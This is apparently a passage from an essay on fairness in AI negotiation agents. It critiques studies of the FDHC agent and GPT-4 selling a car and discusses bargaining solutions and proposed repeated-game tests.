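FDHC came significantly closer to equal gains, and its buyers paid about $330 more on average than they paid GPT-4. They rated the two agents about equally as negotiators, so the higher price did not noticeably harm FDHC's reputation, but nobody asked them whether the deal was fair.

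Shea and Yu also excluded conversations in which a person walked away from a profitable price, which they considered irrational or a misunderstanding. All of these conversations came from the GPT-4 condition. Refusing a profitable but unfair offer is one of the main ways people show what they consider fair, so a test of fairness should count such refusals.

The study cannot distinguish between the four rules, because a single price divides a fixed $1,000 between buyer and seller. If both value money equally and linearly, and get nothing without a deal, the egalitarian, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions all select $13,000, and the utilitarian rule accepts every price in the range. The results show that an agent can steer people towards a chosen split, but not that people prefer that split to another.

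FDHC also does not open with its target. In one conversation it first asked for $14,750, more than the buyer could pay, then came down in steps and accepted $13,000. A machine that bargained this way with the same person every day would teach them to treat its first proposal as a bluff and give them good reason to hold out, though the approach may be sensible for haggling over a car.

Results from language models negotiating with each other are no clearer. In Shea and Yu's simulations, GPT-4 played both sides of the car sale 100 times. The average price was $12,968, close to equal gains, but prices were scattered widely on both sides of the midpoint, and the two sides' gains differed by about $570 on average. The average price alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the models aim for an equal split. With FDHC as the seller, the average difference was about $120, and more than half of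 the deals gave both sides exactly the same gain.

The ten-term car sale in the 2026 experiment by Cosentino and colleagues is better for telling the four rules apart, because the two sides could value the terms differently. But the opening price influenced the agreements, as described earlier, so they are poor evidence for any of the rules.

None of these tests with machines compares the rules in an asymmetric repeated game. The project game would do this if a machine proposed (15, 15) to some people and (27, 11) to others, and half of each group could see the machine's payoffs. The laboratory results suggest that people who see both players' payoffs would push for something closer to (15, 15), provided the payoffs were in something they could compare, such as money.
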